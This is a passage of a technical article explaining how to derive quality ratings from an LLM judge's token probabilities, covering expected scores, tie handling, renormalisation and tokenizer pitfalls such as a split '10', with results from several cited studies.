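# Reading quality ratings from a language model's token probabilities and activations

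## Why not just use the number the model writes?

A large language model can be used to grade text. For example, a user can give it a question, an answer and a description of what a good answer looks like, ask for a number from 1 to 10, and read that number from the reply. A model prompted to rate or compare text is called a judge, and the practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge". *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes it as the dominant way of evaluating language models and points to hundreds of documented deployments in industry.

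Judges matter most where there is no answer key. Tests can check a program, but not a summary, a piece of advice or a short story. Rating such a text without a correct or exemplary answer to compare it with is called reference-free rating. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) lists several uses for it: generating many answers and keeping the best one (Best-of-N selection), training a model towards the better answers in a group, passing the strengths of several large models on to a small one, and sending each question to the model that handles it best. All of these need a score that separates answers of similar quality and stays the same when the rating is repeated. The number a judge writes as text often does neither, because of how the model produces it.

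### From logits to a written number

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step the model computes one real number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and τ is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

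The program that runs the model then has to pick one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would come up in a third of the runs. Lowering the temperature τ makes sampling favor the most probable token more strongly. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1, and sampling becomes greedy decoding as τ approaches 0.

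Suppose a judge is about to write its score and assigns a probability of 0.40 to "7", 0.45 to "8" and 0.15 to "9". Greedy decoding produces 8, while sampling at temperature 1 produces a different score 55% of the time. Suppose the judge assigns 0.15, 0.45 and 0.40 to the same three tokens for a second response. Greedy decoding produces 8 again, so the two responses tie, and keeping only the chosen token discards the fact that the first distribution leans towards 7 and the second towards 9.

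More information is lost earlier in the model's computation. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, is a stack of layers, from about a dozen in small models to a hundred or so in large ones. At every token position, each layer takes in a list of numbers, often several thousand, adds its own output to them and passes the result to the next layer. The list at a given layer and position is called an activation. The logits are computed from the last layer's activation at the last position, so anything the model has computed about a response can affect the score only through the logits.

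Three alternatives use information available before the judge samples its answer. The expected score is the average of the scale's levels, each weighted by the probability of its token. The yes-probability is the probability the judge gives to "yes" when asked whether the response is good. A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict quality from the judge's activations while the judge stays unchanged.

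### The same response, a different number

Girrbach and colleagues measured the shortcomings of written ratings using 5,000 prompts from the Tülu Preference Mixture, where each prompt has a preferred ("chosen") and a less preferred ("rejected") response. Twelve judges, three of them trained specifically for judging, rated the responses one at a time on scales of 1–5 and 1–10. The judges were given a description of each level of the scale and told to write feedback before giving an integer. For each response, the team sampled ten ratings at temperature 0.7 and compared them with the most frequent one, the mode.

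The most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, matched the mode of their own ten draws in 70–80% of ratings. Prometheus-v2 7B and Llama 8B did so in 40–50%. These lower figures are not far above chance, because the mode is calculated from the same draws it is compared with. Ten random draws from five equally likely levels match their own mode about 38% of the time.

Some of this scatter comes from the feedback the judge writes before the score. The judge samples that feedback too, so two runs can contain different criticisms before either gives a score.

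Another weakness of raw agreement is that it depends on how many levels a judge actually uses. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) give an example with two labels, one of which appears 95% of the time. Two raters who assigned labels at random at that rate would still agree on 90.5% of items (0.95² + 0.05²). Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On ordered scales, alpha can count a gap of three levels as a larger disagreement than a gap of one. Haldar and Hockenmaier treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites 0.667 as the conventional minimum.

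Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judge models three times each with identical prompts and measured the agreement between runs as alpha. On SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is faithful to its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two conversations, the values were lower, at 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56.

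These are mostly small or older models, and newer ones can be much steadier. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve judges, several of them recent Claude models, scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam. At temperature 0.7, the same as in the Girrbach experiment, differences between repeated scorings accounted for only 7.8% of the variance in the scores. The prompt asked for the scores in a compact format with a tight length limit, which probably helped by leaving the runs little room to diverge. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0 gave identical scores across three runs in 94% of cases.

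Even with the temperature set to 0, hosted models can still vary, because the provider processes requests in batches and may route them through different parts of the network, as *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) points out. A larger problem is that a repeatable number isn't necessarily a better one. On SummaC, Haldar and Hockenmaier compared a single sampled run with greedy decoding and with a majority vote over three sampled runs, using balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries).

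| Judge | One sampled run | Greedy decoding | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 58.4 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4 | 79.2 | 80.6 |

Greedy decoding was slightly worse than a single random draw for all three judges, and the vote was better than either. The gains are small, one to three points, but they suggest that the spread of a judge's answers contains information that greedy decoding discards. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a similar result on a small set of 30 responses. As the temperature rose, the typical spread of five repeated scores grew from 0.07 to 1.01 points, but their averages ordered the responses about as well as before.

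Stability can also hide a bias. Norman and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0 on pairs of responses, showing each pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, but both strongly favoured one position regardless of which response was there.

### Crowding and ties

Changing the temperature does not fix the other defect, which is that ratings cluster near the top of the scale. In the Girrbach experiment, the chosen responses often averaged above 8 on the ten-level scale, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 also gave the rejected responses averages between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses look strong when a judge sees them alone.

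In later work, scores also cluster near the top of the scale. In *Preserving What Matters* (2026), a judge scored summaries by five models on three public benchmarks, and no model averaged below 9.972 out of 10 for avoiding hallucination. In *Before the Action* (2026), 95–98% of scores in scientific domains were 4.0 or higher on a 1–5 scale, while head-to-head comparisons of the same submissions still separated the models.

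Sometimes, though, the scores are crowded because the texts really are that good. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found crowded scores for translations and summaries that were themselves the reference answers. When some of the judges scored real system output instead, each gave a lower average score and a wider spread of scores. Good texts can explain only part of the Girrbach result, because half the responses there had lost a comparison, though a rejected response can still be decent.

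Crowded scores produce ties, which Girrbach and colleagues counted using two measures of agreement with GPT-4's preferences. Strict agreement is the share of pairs in which the response GPT-4 preferred gets the higher score, and lenient agreement also counts ties as correct. For Llama 70B on the 1–5 scale, strict agreement was 50.1% and lenient agreement was 92.6%, so the two responses tied in 42.5% of pairs. The rejected response scored higher in only 7.4%. When the model gave the two responses different scores, it agreed with GPT-4 87% of the time.

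Any single score for such a judge depends on how ties are counted. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) calculates pairwise accuracy by giving 1 point for the right winner, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for the wrong winner. Llama 70B, with 50.1% right and 42.5% tied, therefore scores 50.1 + 42.5/2, or about 71%. Breaking ties with a coin toss, as Girrbach and colleagues do in their later comparisons, gives the same result on average. They warn that this makes a judge that ties often look better than it is, since one with 40% right, 10% wrong and 50% tied scores 65%. That score is accurate for someone who must pick a winner every time, because a coin toss is right half the time, but 25 of the 65 points come from the tosses.

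A finer scale seems like the natural way to reduce ties. The tie rates and accuracies below are calculated from the strict and lenient figures that Girrbach and colleagues report for the two scales.

| Judge | Ties, 1–5 | Ties, 1–10 | Pairwise accuracy, 1–5 | Pairwise accuracy, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 42.5% | 27.1% | 71.4% | 74.8% |
| Selene 70B | 43.8% | 34.0% | 71.9% | 73.4% |
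| Qwen2.5 70B | 51.8% | 44.2% | 61.6% | 61.0% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 69.0% | 33.8% | 51.4% | 51.2% |

Ties fell for all twelve judges, but accuracy changed little, with results ranging from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 3.4. InternLM2.5 20B halved its ties but its accuracy stayed at chance, so its extra levels added only noise. The comparison is imperfect because the ten-level prompt described ten levels but still told the judge to write an integer between 1 and 5. Wang and colleagues saw something similar with greedy decoding on RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs. When they moved from nine levels to 99, the share of tied pairs went from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o and from 35% to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B.

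### Getting the order right and getting the ratings right

Pairwise accuracy measures only whether the two answers in a pair are ordered correctly. AUROC also measures order, but for answers labelled correct or wrong. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counted as half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The two answers may belong to different questions, so AUROC, unlike pairwise accuracy, also drops when a judge is generous on one question and harsh on the next.

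Other experiments use correlation to compare scores with ratings that people have given on a scale. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line in a plot of score against human rating. It is the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only how well the two orders agree. The lowest value gets rank 1, the next gets 2 and so on, with ties sharing an average rank.

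These measures can give very different results for the same judge. One example uses five responses with invented ratings, where the fine score is a number between 0 and 1, such as a yes-probability.

| Response | Average human rating (1–5) | Written rating (1–5) | Fine score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3 | 0.01 |
| B | 2.0 | 3 | 0.02 |
| C | 4.6 | 5 | 0.03 |
| D | 4.8 | 5 | 0.04 |
| E | 5.0 | 5 | 0.99 |

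The fine score ranks all five answers correctly, so its Spearman correlation is 1 and its pairwise accuracy is 100%. Its Pearson correlation with the human ratings is only 0.48, because four of its five values are near zero while people rated B and C far apart. The written rating has a Pearson correlation of 0.98, but it ties four of the ten pairs, so its pairwise accuracy is 80% and it doesn't distinguish between C, D and E. The fine score is therefore better for choosing one answer out of the five, while the written rating or a rescaled fine score is better for judging roughly how good each answer is.

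Even a high correlation with human scores doesn't show that a judge's scores are at the right level or that the gaps between them are the right size. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human rater scored the same 20 pairs of raw and cleaned-up code. They ranked the code similarly, with a correlation of 0.77, but the improvement was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the human's. Sunkavalli's twelve judges all had similar Pearson correlations with the human essay scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it on the 1,000-point scale. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harsher judges. Shifting Nova Lite's scores by a constant, estimated from 100 essays with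 human marks, reduced that to 10%, but another 16% of essays then passed that had failed on the human score.

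## How is an expected score computed?

The expected score entered the rating of text by language models with Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, a method for grading summaries and dialogue on criteria such as coherence. They too had found that written ratings crowd together and tie, and that models mostly write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. Their remedy was to multiply each level of the scale by the probability the judge gives it, and to add up the results:

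score = Σᵢ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the levels of the scale, and p(sᵢ) is the probability of the token for level sᵢ. G-Eval uses only the probabilities of the possible scores, whereas an earlier method, GPTScore, used the probability of the evaluated text itself, on the assumption that good text is more probable.

### From the prompt to the weighted sum

The prompt has to make the judge write the score immediately. G-Eval ends its prompt with a form marked "scores ONLY", followed by the name of the criterion and a colon. The prompt also contains evaluation steps, such as finding the article's main points and checking that the summary covers them. The model writes these steps once, from the criteria, and G-Eval reuses them for every summary. For their expected scores, Girrbach and colleagues used a simpler prompt, instructing the judge to write exactly one integer from 0 to 10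 and no other text.

The program then reads the probabilities for the first token of the reply. It doesn't sample a token, so the score is free of the randomness that makes written ratings vary. This fails if the judge's reply would start with something other than a digit, such as "Score:" or a line break, because the digits then have little probability at that position. With models they ran themselves, Wang and colleagues prevented this by writing the start of the reply, for example "Rating A:", and reading the probabilities for the next token.

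If the judge writes freely before giving its score, the program has to find the position of the score. When the prompt specified a reply format, Wang and colleagues used that format to find it. Otherwise, they took the last position at which the score tokens had a combined probability above one half. If no position qualified, they gave the response being judged a 1, the lowest score, so it was penalized for the judge's formatting error.

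The next step is to collect the score tokens, and one level can have several. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, part of the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, explains that the Qwen tokenizer splits " tokenization" into " token" and "ization", with the space in the first token. Similarly, "C" and " C" can be separate tokens, and the program should add their probabilities. Many tokenizers keep digits separate from the space before them. If the judge is about to write a space and then a 7, the space token gets the probability, and the program has to read the 7's probability one position later.

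Finally, the program divides by the total probability of the score tokens, so that their shares sum to 1. This is called renormalisation, and it gives the usual form of the expected score:

E = Σₛ s × p(s) / Σₛ p(s)

Model interfaces usually return the logarithms of probabilities, which must first be converted back to probabilities. *AXIS* (2025), which uses a judge to grade explanations of anomalies in time series, takes the log-probabilities of the tokens 1 to 5, applies the exponential function to each and divides each result by their total. For example, log-probabilities of −0.92, −0.80 and −1.90 for "7", "8" and "9" become 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15.

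Those are the probabilities from the example in the previous section, where two responses tied because 8 was the most probable score for both. Their expected scores differ:

- First response: 0.40 × 7 + 0.45 × 8 + 0.15 × 9 = 7.75
- Second response: 0.15 × 7 + 0.45 × 8 + 0.40 × 9 = 8.25

The temperature should stay at 1 in this calculation, as it did for Wang and colleagues. A lower temperature would distort the average. At τ = 0.5 the first response would score 7.64, and its score would approach 8 as τ approaches 0.

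### Why the mean?

Suppose that the judge's probabilities are a reasonable account of what the true score S might be, and that one number a has to stand for all of them. The best choice of a depends on which errors matter. If the cost is the square of the error, the expected cost splits into two parts:

E[(S − a)²] = Var(S) + (E[S] − a)²

The variance of S doesn't depend on a, and the second part is zero when a is the mean, so the mean minimises the expected squared error. If all misses are equally bad regardless of size, the expected loss is the probability that S differs from a, and the best choice is the most probable score. For the first response above, reporting 8 gives an expected squared error of 0.55 and is exactly right 45% of the time. Reporting 7.75 lowers the expected squared error to 0.49 but is never exactly right, because 7.75 isn't a level of the scale.

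For most uses of a quality rating, being off by one level is better than being off by four, which favours the mean. This argument is weaker if the judge's probabilities don't reflect the true score well. For example, if a judge is too generous, its expected scores will be too high.

An average also treats the levels as evenly spaced. Suppose one response certainly deserves a 4, while another is equally likely to deserve a 3 or a 5. Both have an expected score of 4, but if the step from 4 to 5 is twice as large as the step from 3 to 4, the second response is better on average. Wang and colleagues point out that methods that don't take an average, such as the median, rank responses the same way however the levels are spaced.

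### Other ways to compare two distributions

Wang and colleagues define several alternatives to the mean and the most probable score. Some of them turn each distribution into a level of the scale:

- The rounded mean is the level closest to the expected score.
- The median is the lowest level at which the probabilities, added up from the bottom of the scale, reach one half.
- The 1st percentile is the lowest level at which they reach 1%, so even a small chance of a very bad score decides the rating.

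The risk-averse mean is the expected score minus a penalty, the lower semi-deviation √E[max(E[X] − X, 0)²], where X is the score. The lower semi-deviation is like a standard deviation but counts only scores below the expected score.

The probability of superiority compares two responses directly. It is P(X₁ > X₂) − P(X₁ < X₂), where X₁ and X₂ are drawn independently from the judge's score distributions for the two responses. This is how much more often the first response would win than lose if the judge's scores were sampled repeatedly.

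These methods can give different results. In the next example, the judge gives response A a 100% chance of a 7. It gives response B an 80% chance of an 8 and a 20% chance of a 4, perhaps because B may contain a serious mistake.

| Method | Response A | Response B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable score | 7 | 8 | B |
| Mean | 7 | 7.2 | B |
| Rounded mean | 7 | 7 | Tie |
| Median | 7 | 8 | B |
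| 1st percentile | 7 | 4 | A |
| Risk-averse mean | 7 | 5.77 | A |
| Probability of superiority | | | B, by 0.6 |

The probability of superiority can also rank responses in a cycle. For example, three responses rated on a scale from 1 to 9 might each have three equally likely scores: 2, 4 and 9 for the first, 1, 6 and 8 for the second, and 3, 5 and 7 for the third. The first beats the second in five of the nine possible combinations, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five. No response is best by this measure, while the mean gives all three a 5. The mean is more convenient for choosing one answer out of many because single numbers always produce a consistent order.

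### Probability outside the score tokens

Neither G-Eval's formula nor the one that Girrbach and colleagues print renormalises by dividing by the score tokens' total probability. This makes little difference if those tokens hold nearly all the probability. Otherwise, omitting the division has the same effect as giving every other token a score of zero.

On a 1–5 scale, for example, a judge might give one response a probability of 0.45 on "4", 0.45 on "5" and 0.10 on tokens that aren't scores. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives 4.05. A second response with 0.60 on "4" and 0.40 on "5" gets 4.40, so it ranks higher. Renormalising over the score tokens raises the first response to 4.50 and leaves the second at 4.40, which reverses the ranking.

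The shortfall can matter even when it doesn't change the ranking. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the plain sum with GPT-4o as the judge, on a scale from 0 to 100 where low scores mark harmful responses. If 5% of the probability fell on non-score tokens, a response that should score 90 would get 85.5 and look slightly more harmful.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to G-Eval and renormalise with a softmax. But their printed formula applies the exponential function to the probabilities rather than their logarithms, which would flatten the distribution almost completely. On a scale from 1 to 100, a judge with all its probability on 100 would produce a score of 51.3, and one with all its probability on 1 would produce 49.7. The accompanying text mentions turning the probabilities into logits first, so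 this may only be a notation error.

The whole *TrustJudge* scoring method improved only slightly on a plain sum. For four judges, it lowered the share of response pairs whose scores contradict a head-to-head comparison by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. The method also uses a finer scoring scale, so renormalisation may account for only part of the reduction.

Renormalisation can also hide a judge's failure to give a rating. If the score tokens hold 2% of the probability, dividing by 0.02 turns them into a normal-looking distribution, although the judge was almost certainly about to write something else. Girrbach and colleagues tested Prometheus-v2 7B, a model trained to rate text, on a ten-level scale. Its written ratings had an average pairwise accuracy of 0.66, but its expected scores got 0.00 on all ten benchmarks. Guessing would get about 0.50, so zero on every benchmark suggests a lack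 of usable scores rather than bad judgment. They explain that the model doesn't follow the prompt. It helps to record the total probability of the score tokens with each expected score, and to discard or repeat the rating when that total is low.

An interface that returns only the most probable tokens causes a similar loss. Suppose a judge gives 0.50 to "9", 0.20 to "8", 0.10 to "10", 0.08 to "7", 0.07 to "6" and 0.05 to "5". The expected score is 8.33. If the interface returned only the top three tokens, the three lowest scores would drop out and the renormalised score would be 8.88. Longer lists reduce the error, but they can still be too short for a fine scale. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash returned at most 20 tokens per position, and a judge using a 100-level scale can spread its probability over more levels than that. Where an interface returns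 no probabilities, repeated sampling can estimate them, as Liu and colleagues did with 20 samples per rating from GPT-4.

### When "10" is two tokens

A more damaging error can occur when a score takes two tokens to write. Some tokenizers store "10" as a single token, while others split it into "1" and "0". If it is split, a program that reads only the next token can't distinguish a score of 10 from a score of 1.

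Suppose a judge scoring a response from 0 to 10 gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 to the scores 7, 8, 9 and 10. For a better response, it gives 0.2 to 9 and 0.8 to 10.

| Response | Correct expected score | With "10" read as "1" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Better | 9.8 | 2.6 |

The order reverses because probability on the top score now pulls the average towards the bottom of the scale. The error barely changes the scores of weak responses and distorts those of the best responses most. The resulting scores look plausible and stay within the scale, and renormalisation doesn't reveal the error because the score tokens still hold all the probability.

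This may explain why, in the experiments by Girrbach and colleagues, the expected score did well with three judges but poorly with all three Qwen models, as these average pairwise accuracies over ten benchmarks show. The paper uses two labels for one of the models, Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen2.5 70B, and the previous section used the second.

| Judge | Expected score | Yes-probability | Written rating, ten levels |
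|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Girrbach and colleagues attribute the failure to poorly calibrated logits, meaning the output probabilities don't reflect the model's actual assessment. But the yes-probability comes from the same kind of logits, and the Qwen models were the three best judges in the table on that measure, so the problem was specific to reading scores from the number probabilities.

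The tokenizer is a likely cause. The original Qwen tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, according to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) and tokenizer documentation on Mintlify, which also lists a vocabulary of 151,643 regular tokens. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) gives the same vocabulary size for Qwen3, which suggests that the tokenizer carried over. In late 2026, *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen* (2026) found that Qwen3.8 still uses one token per digit, whereas MiniMax-M3.1-Flash groups up to three digits. Llama 3.1 apparently keeps two-digit numbers whole, since Wang and colleagues read scores on a 99-level scale from a single Llama token.

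Girrbach and colleagues use a prompt that allows a score of 10, and their method takes the probabilities of "the next predicted token". But a Qwen judge has no single token for 10.

The errors also fit a reversal better than noise. Qwen3 32B's accuracy was below 0.50 on five of the ten benchmarks, with a low of 0.39 on JudgeBench. Ties counted as wrong could also explain accuracy below 0.50, but negative correlations are harder to explain that way. Qwen3 32B's expected scores had a Pearson correlation of −0.11 with human ratings on BiGGen Bench and −0.10 with the reference ratings on Vicuna-Eval. In another test, Girrbach and colleagues compared each judge's ranking of responses from 22 models with a ranking by GPT-5-Mini. Qwen3 14B had a Spearman correlation of −0.15 using expected scores, but 0.41 using the yes-probability and 0.40 using written ratings. Ordinary miscalibration, such as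 overconfidence or consistently high scores, makes scores less informative without reversing their order.

Misread tens explain other results less well. If they are the cause, they should reduce agreement with the reference ratings most on benchmarks with many excellent responses. The negative correlation on Vicuna-Eval fits this explanation, since that benchmark has the highest average reference rating of the single-rating benchmarks, 4.15 out of 5. But Qwen3 32B's correlation was −0.11 with the human ratings on BiGGen Bench and 0.62 with the ratings on MT-Bench, even though both sets of ratings average 3.49. On LFQA, a set of long answers to questions, the Qwen judges reached accuracies of 0.77 and 0.78, as good as the other models. That would make sense if they rarely gave those answers a 10, but the paper doesn't report how often each judge used the top score.

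A rival explanation is that the prompt left on Qwen3's reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Most of the probability would then have been on tokens other than scores. But this would probably have made the yes-probability less reliable too, and Qwen2.5 has no such mode. The program may also have handled "10" differently. If it had counted the probability of "1" towards both 1 and 10, the plain sums in the example above would have been 9.3 and 10.6, which are too high but in the right order.

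The paper links no code that would settle whether split scores are the cause, and no source confirms it. This explanation is therefore an inference, though a better supported one than poor calibration. Running the same Qwen judges on a scale from 0 to 9 would be an easy test. If their accuracy rose to the level of the other models, the tokenizer was the cause.

### Avoiding split scores

The simplest precaution is to check, before using a scale, that the judge's tokenizer encodes each score as a single token. A scale that ends at 9 passes this test with any tokenizer that has a token for each digit. Wang and colleagues used the levels 1 to 9 in their main experiments.

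If the scale has to include 10, the program can calculate the probability of the whole number. It reads the probability of "1", adds "1" to the prompt and runs the judge again to read the probability of "0" at the next position. The product of the two is the probability of 10:

p("10") = p("1") × p("0" after "1")

If "1" has a probability of 0.42 and "0" follows it with a probability of 0.95, then a score of 10 has a probability of 0.40 and a score of 1 has the remaining 0.02. Checking what follows the "1" takes one extra step on a scale from 0 to 10. A scale from 0 to 100 would need about ten extra steps, because most first digits can lead to several scores.

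Kwok and colleagues, who use judges to compare the work of AI agents, replaced digits with letters to read a 20-level rating from one token. Each letter v has a probability p(v) and stands for a number φ(v), and the expected score is Σ p(v) × φ(v), summed over the letters. They average this score over several criteria and repeated runs.

The 20 levels also matched the number of tokens that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned. With Qwen 3.6 35B as the judge, the method picked the better of two robot videos in 87.4% of 500 pairs, so expected scores can work well with a Qwen model. This test used videos, a newer model and averaging over eight runs, so it differs too much from the Girrbach experiment to show what went wrong there.

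When the grades are letters, the prompt has to state which end of the alphabet is best, because "A" is the top grade in many schools but the first step of an ascending scale. "A" and "I" are also English words that can begin a sentence. If the judge is about to write "A strong answer overall", the program will count the probability of that "A" as the probability of a grade. Starting the reply for the judge, or asking for the letter between tags as Kwok and colleagues do, makes this much less likely.

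## When does the expected score beat the written rating?

Wang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing the expected score against the most probable score, which is what a judge writes under greedy decoding. They used GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B as judges. The test data were 2,985 response pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which all the human raters agreed. The judges rated responses one at a time, scored two in the same prompt, or only named the better one, with and without writing an explanation first. Averaging over the judge's probabilities was more accurate than taking its most probable answer in 92 of 120 cases.

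The effect is easiest to see when the judge rates each response separately. These are the pairwise accuracies, in percent, on a scale from 1 to 9 with no explanation:

| Judge | RewardBench, most probable score | RewardBench, expected score | MT-Bench, most probable score | MT-Bench, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 71.9 | 81.5 |
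| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 81.6 |

On RewardBench, both models gained most on maths and programming, GPT-4o by 7.7 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 17.1. When the judges wrote an explanation before the score, their overall RewardBench gains shrank to 2.3 and 3.1 points respectively, for reasons covered in a later section.

### Where the gain comes from

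Because pairwise accuracy counts a tie as half, the gain splits into two parts:

gain = t × (a − 0.5) + (1 − t) × d

Here t is the share of pairs that tie on the written rating, a is the expected score's accuracy on those pairs, and d is how much more accurate the expected score is than the written rating on the remaining pairs. Wang and colleagues report all three for two of their judges, so we can calculate how much of the gain comes from ties.

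| Judge and benchmark | Pairs tied on the written rating | Expected score's accuracy on those pairs | Gain from ties (points) | Total gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 17% | 72% | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 35% | 69% | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 21% | 62% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 45% | 71% | 9.5 | 9.6 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from pairs with tied written ratings. On the other pairs, the expected score was better by only 0.1 to 1.0 points.

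The expected score gains accuracy because it picks the right response in 62–72% of the tied pairs. A coin toss would also break every tie, but it would gain nothing because a would be 0.5. The probabilities therefore contain information about quality that the written rating leaves out. That information is weaker than what the written rating provides. When GPT-4o's written ratings differed on RewardBench, they were right about 91% of the time.

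If this explanation is correct, the expected score should stop helping when ties are impossible. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank six or seven responses from best to worst, with no ties, and compared the written order with one based on the probability of each response at each rank. Using the probabilities made almost no difference to accuracy on three benchmarks, changing it from 86.1% to 86.4%, from 69.9% to 69.4% and from 86.8% to 85.9%. The gain was also small, 0.2 points on RewardBench, when GPT-4o scored both responses in the same prompt without an explanation.

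Another kind of tie appears when a judge names the better of two responses but favours one position. Evaluators usually correct for this by asking twice, with the order swapped. Suppose the judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The two written verdicts cancel out into a tie, but A's average probability is 0.65. In one test on RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B could call the first response better, equal or worse. Combining its two written verdicts gave an accuracy of 56.7%. Averaging the probabilities from both orders and then taking the most probable verdict gave 73.1%, and using the mean instead gave 73.2%, so nearly all of the gain came from combining the probabilities before choosing a verdict.

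Taking the mean helps only if the judge tends to favor the better response. On Chat Hard, RewardBench's category of difficult conversations, the mean won only 11 of 24 comparisons. When Mistral-7B explained its reasoning before naming the better response, its accuracy there was 51.0% with written verdicts but 39.3% with the mean. Contradictory verdicts had kept the accuracy near 50%, and the probabilities showed a preference for the worse responses.

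Wang and colleagues' other ways of using the whole distribution performed about as well as the mean. The risk-averse mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. On MT-Bench, it raised accuracy by 0.2 points for GPT-4o and lowered it by 0.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

Using a cautious score, such as a low percentile of the rating distribution, seemed to help more when the score had to be a whole level of the scale. For Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench, the 1st percentile was right 79.2% of the time and the median 73.9%. But the 1st percentile tied in only 23% of pairs, against 40% for the median, so fewer ties may explain much of the difference.

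### Why a longer scale doesn't replace the average

As the first section showed, many pairs of responses still get tied written ratings when the scale has 99 levels instead of nine. On those pairs, the expected score picked the right response 73% of the time for GPT-4o and 70% for Llama-3.1-8B. The written ratings were also less accurate with 99 levels, falling from 84.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 72.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

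One reason is that judges give round numbers more probability. When GPT-4o rated MT-Bench responses on the 99-level scale after an explanation, multiples of five had an average probability of 0.036 each, while the numbers next to them averaged 0.002. The most probable score is therefore usually a round number, and most levels go unused.

The rounded mean avoids this problem. With GPT-4o, moving from nine levels to 99 reduced its ties from 16% of pairs to 3% and raised its accuracy from 85.2% to 86.5%. With Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.5%. A long scale can therefore work for someone who needs whole-number ratings, as long as the ratings are rounded means.

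The longer scale did not improve the unrounded expected score. Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 79.3%, and GPT-4o fell from 88.0% to 86.7%. Missing probabilities may explain part of GPT-4o's drop, because OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens. On RewardBench with the 99-level scale, the score tokens among those 20 held an average of 88% of the probability.

The expected score also depends less on the choice of scale. Wang and colleagues measured how much the preferred responses changed between a nine-level scale and a 99-level scale, using an index that runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete reversal). For Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, the index was 0.20 for the most probable score and 0.04 for the expected score.

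### Ties between the work of two agents

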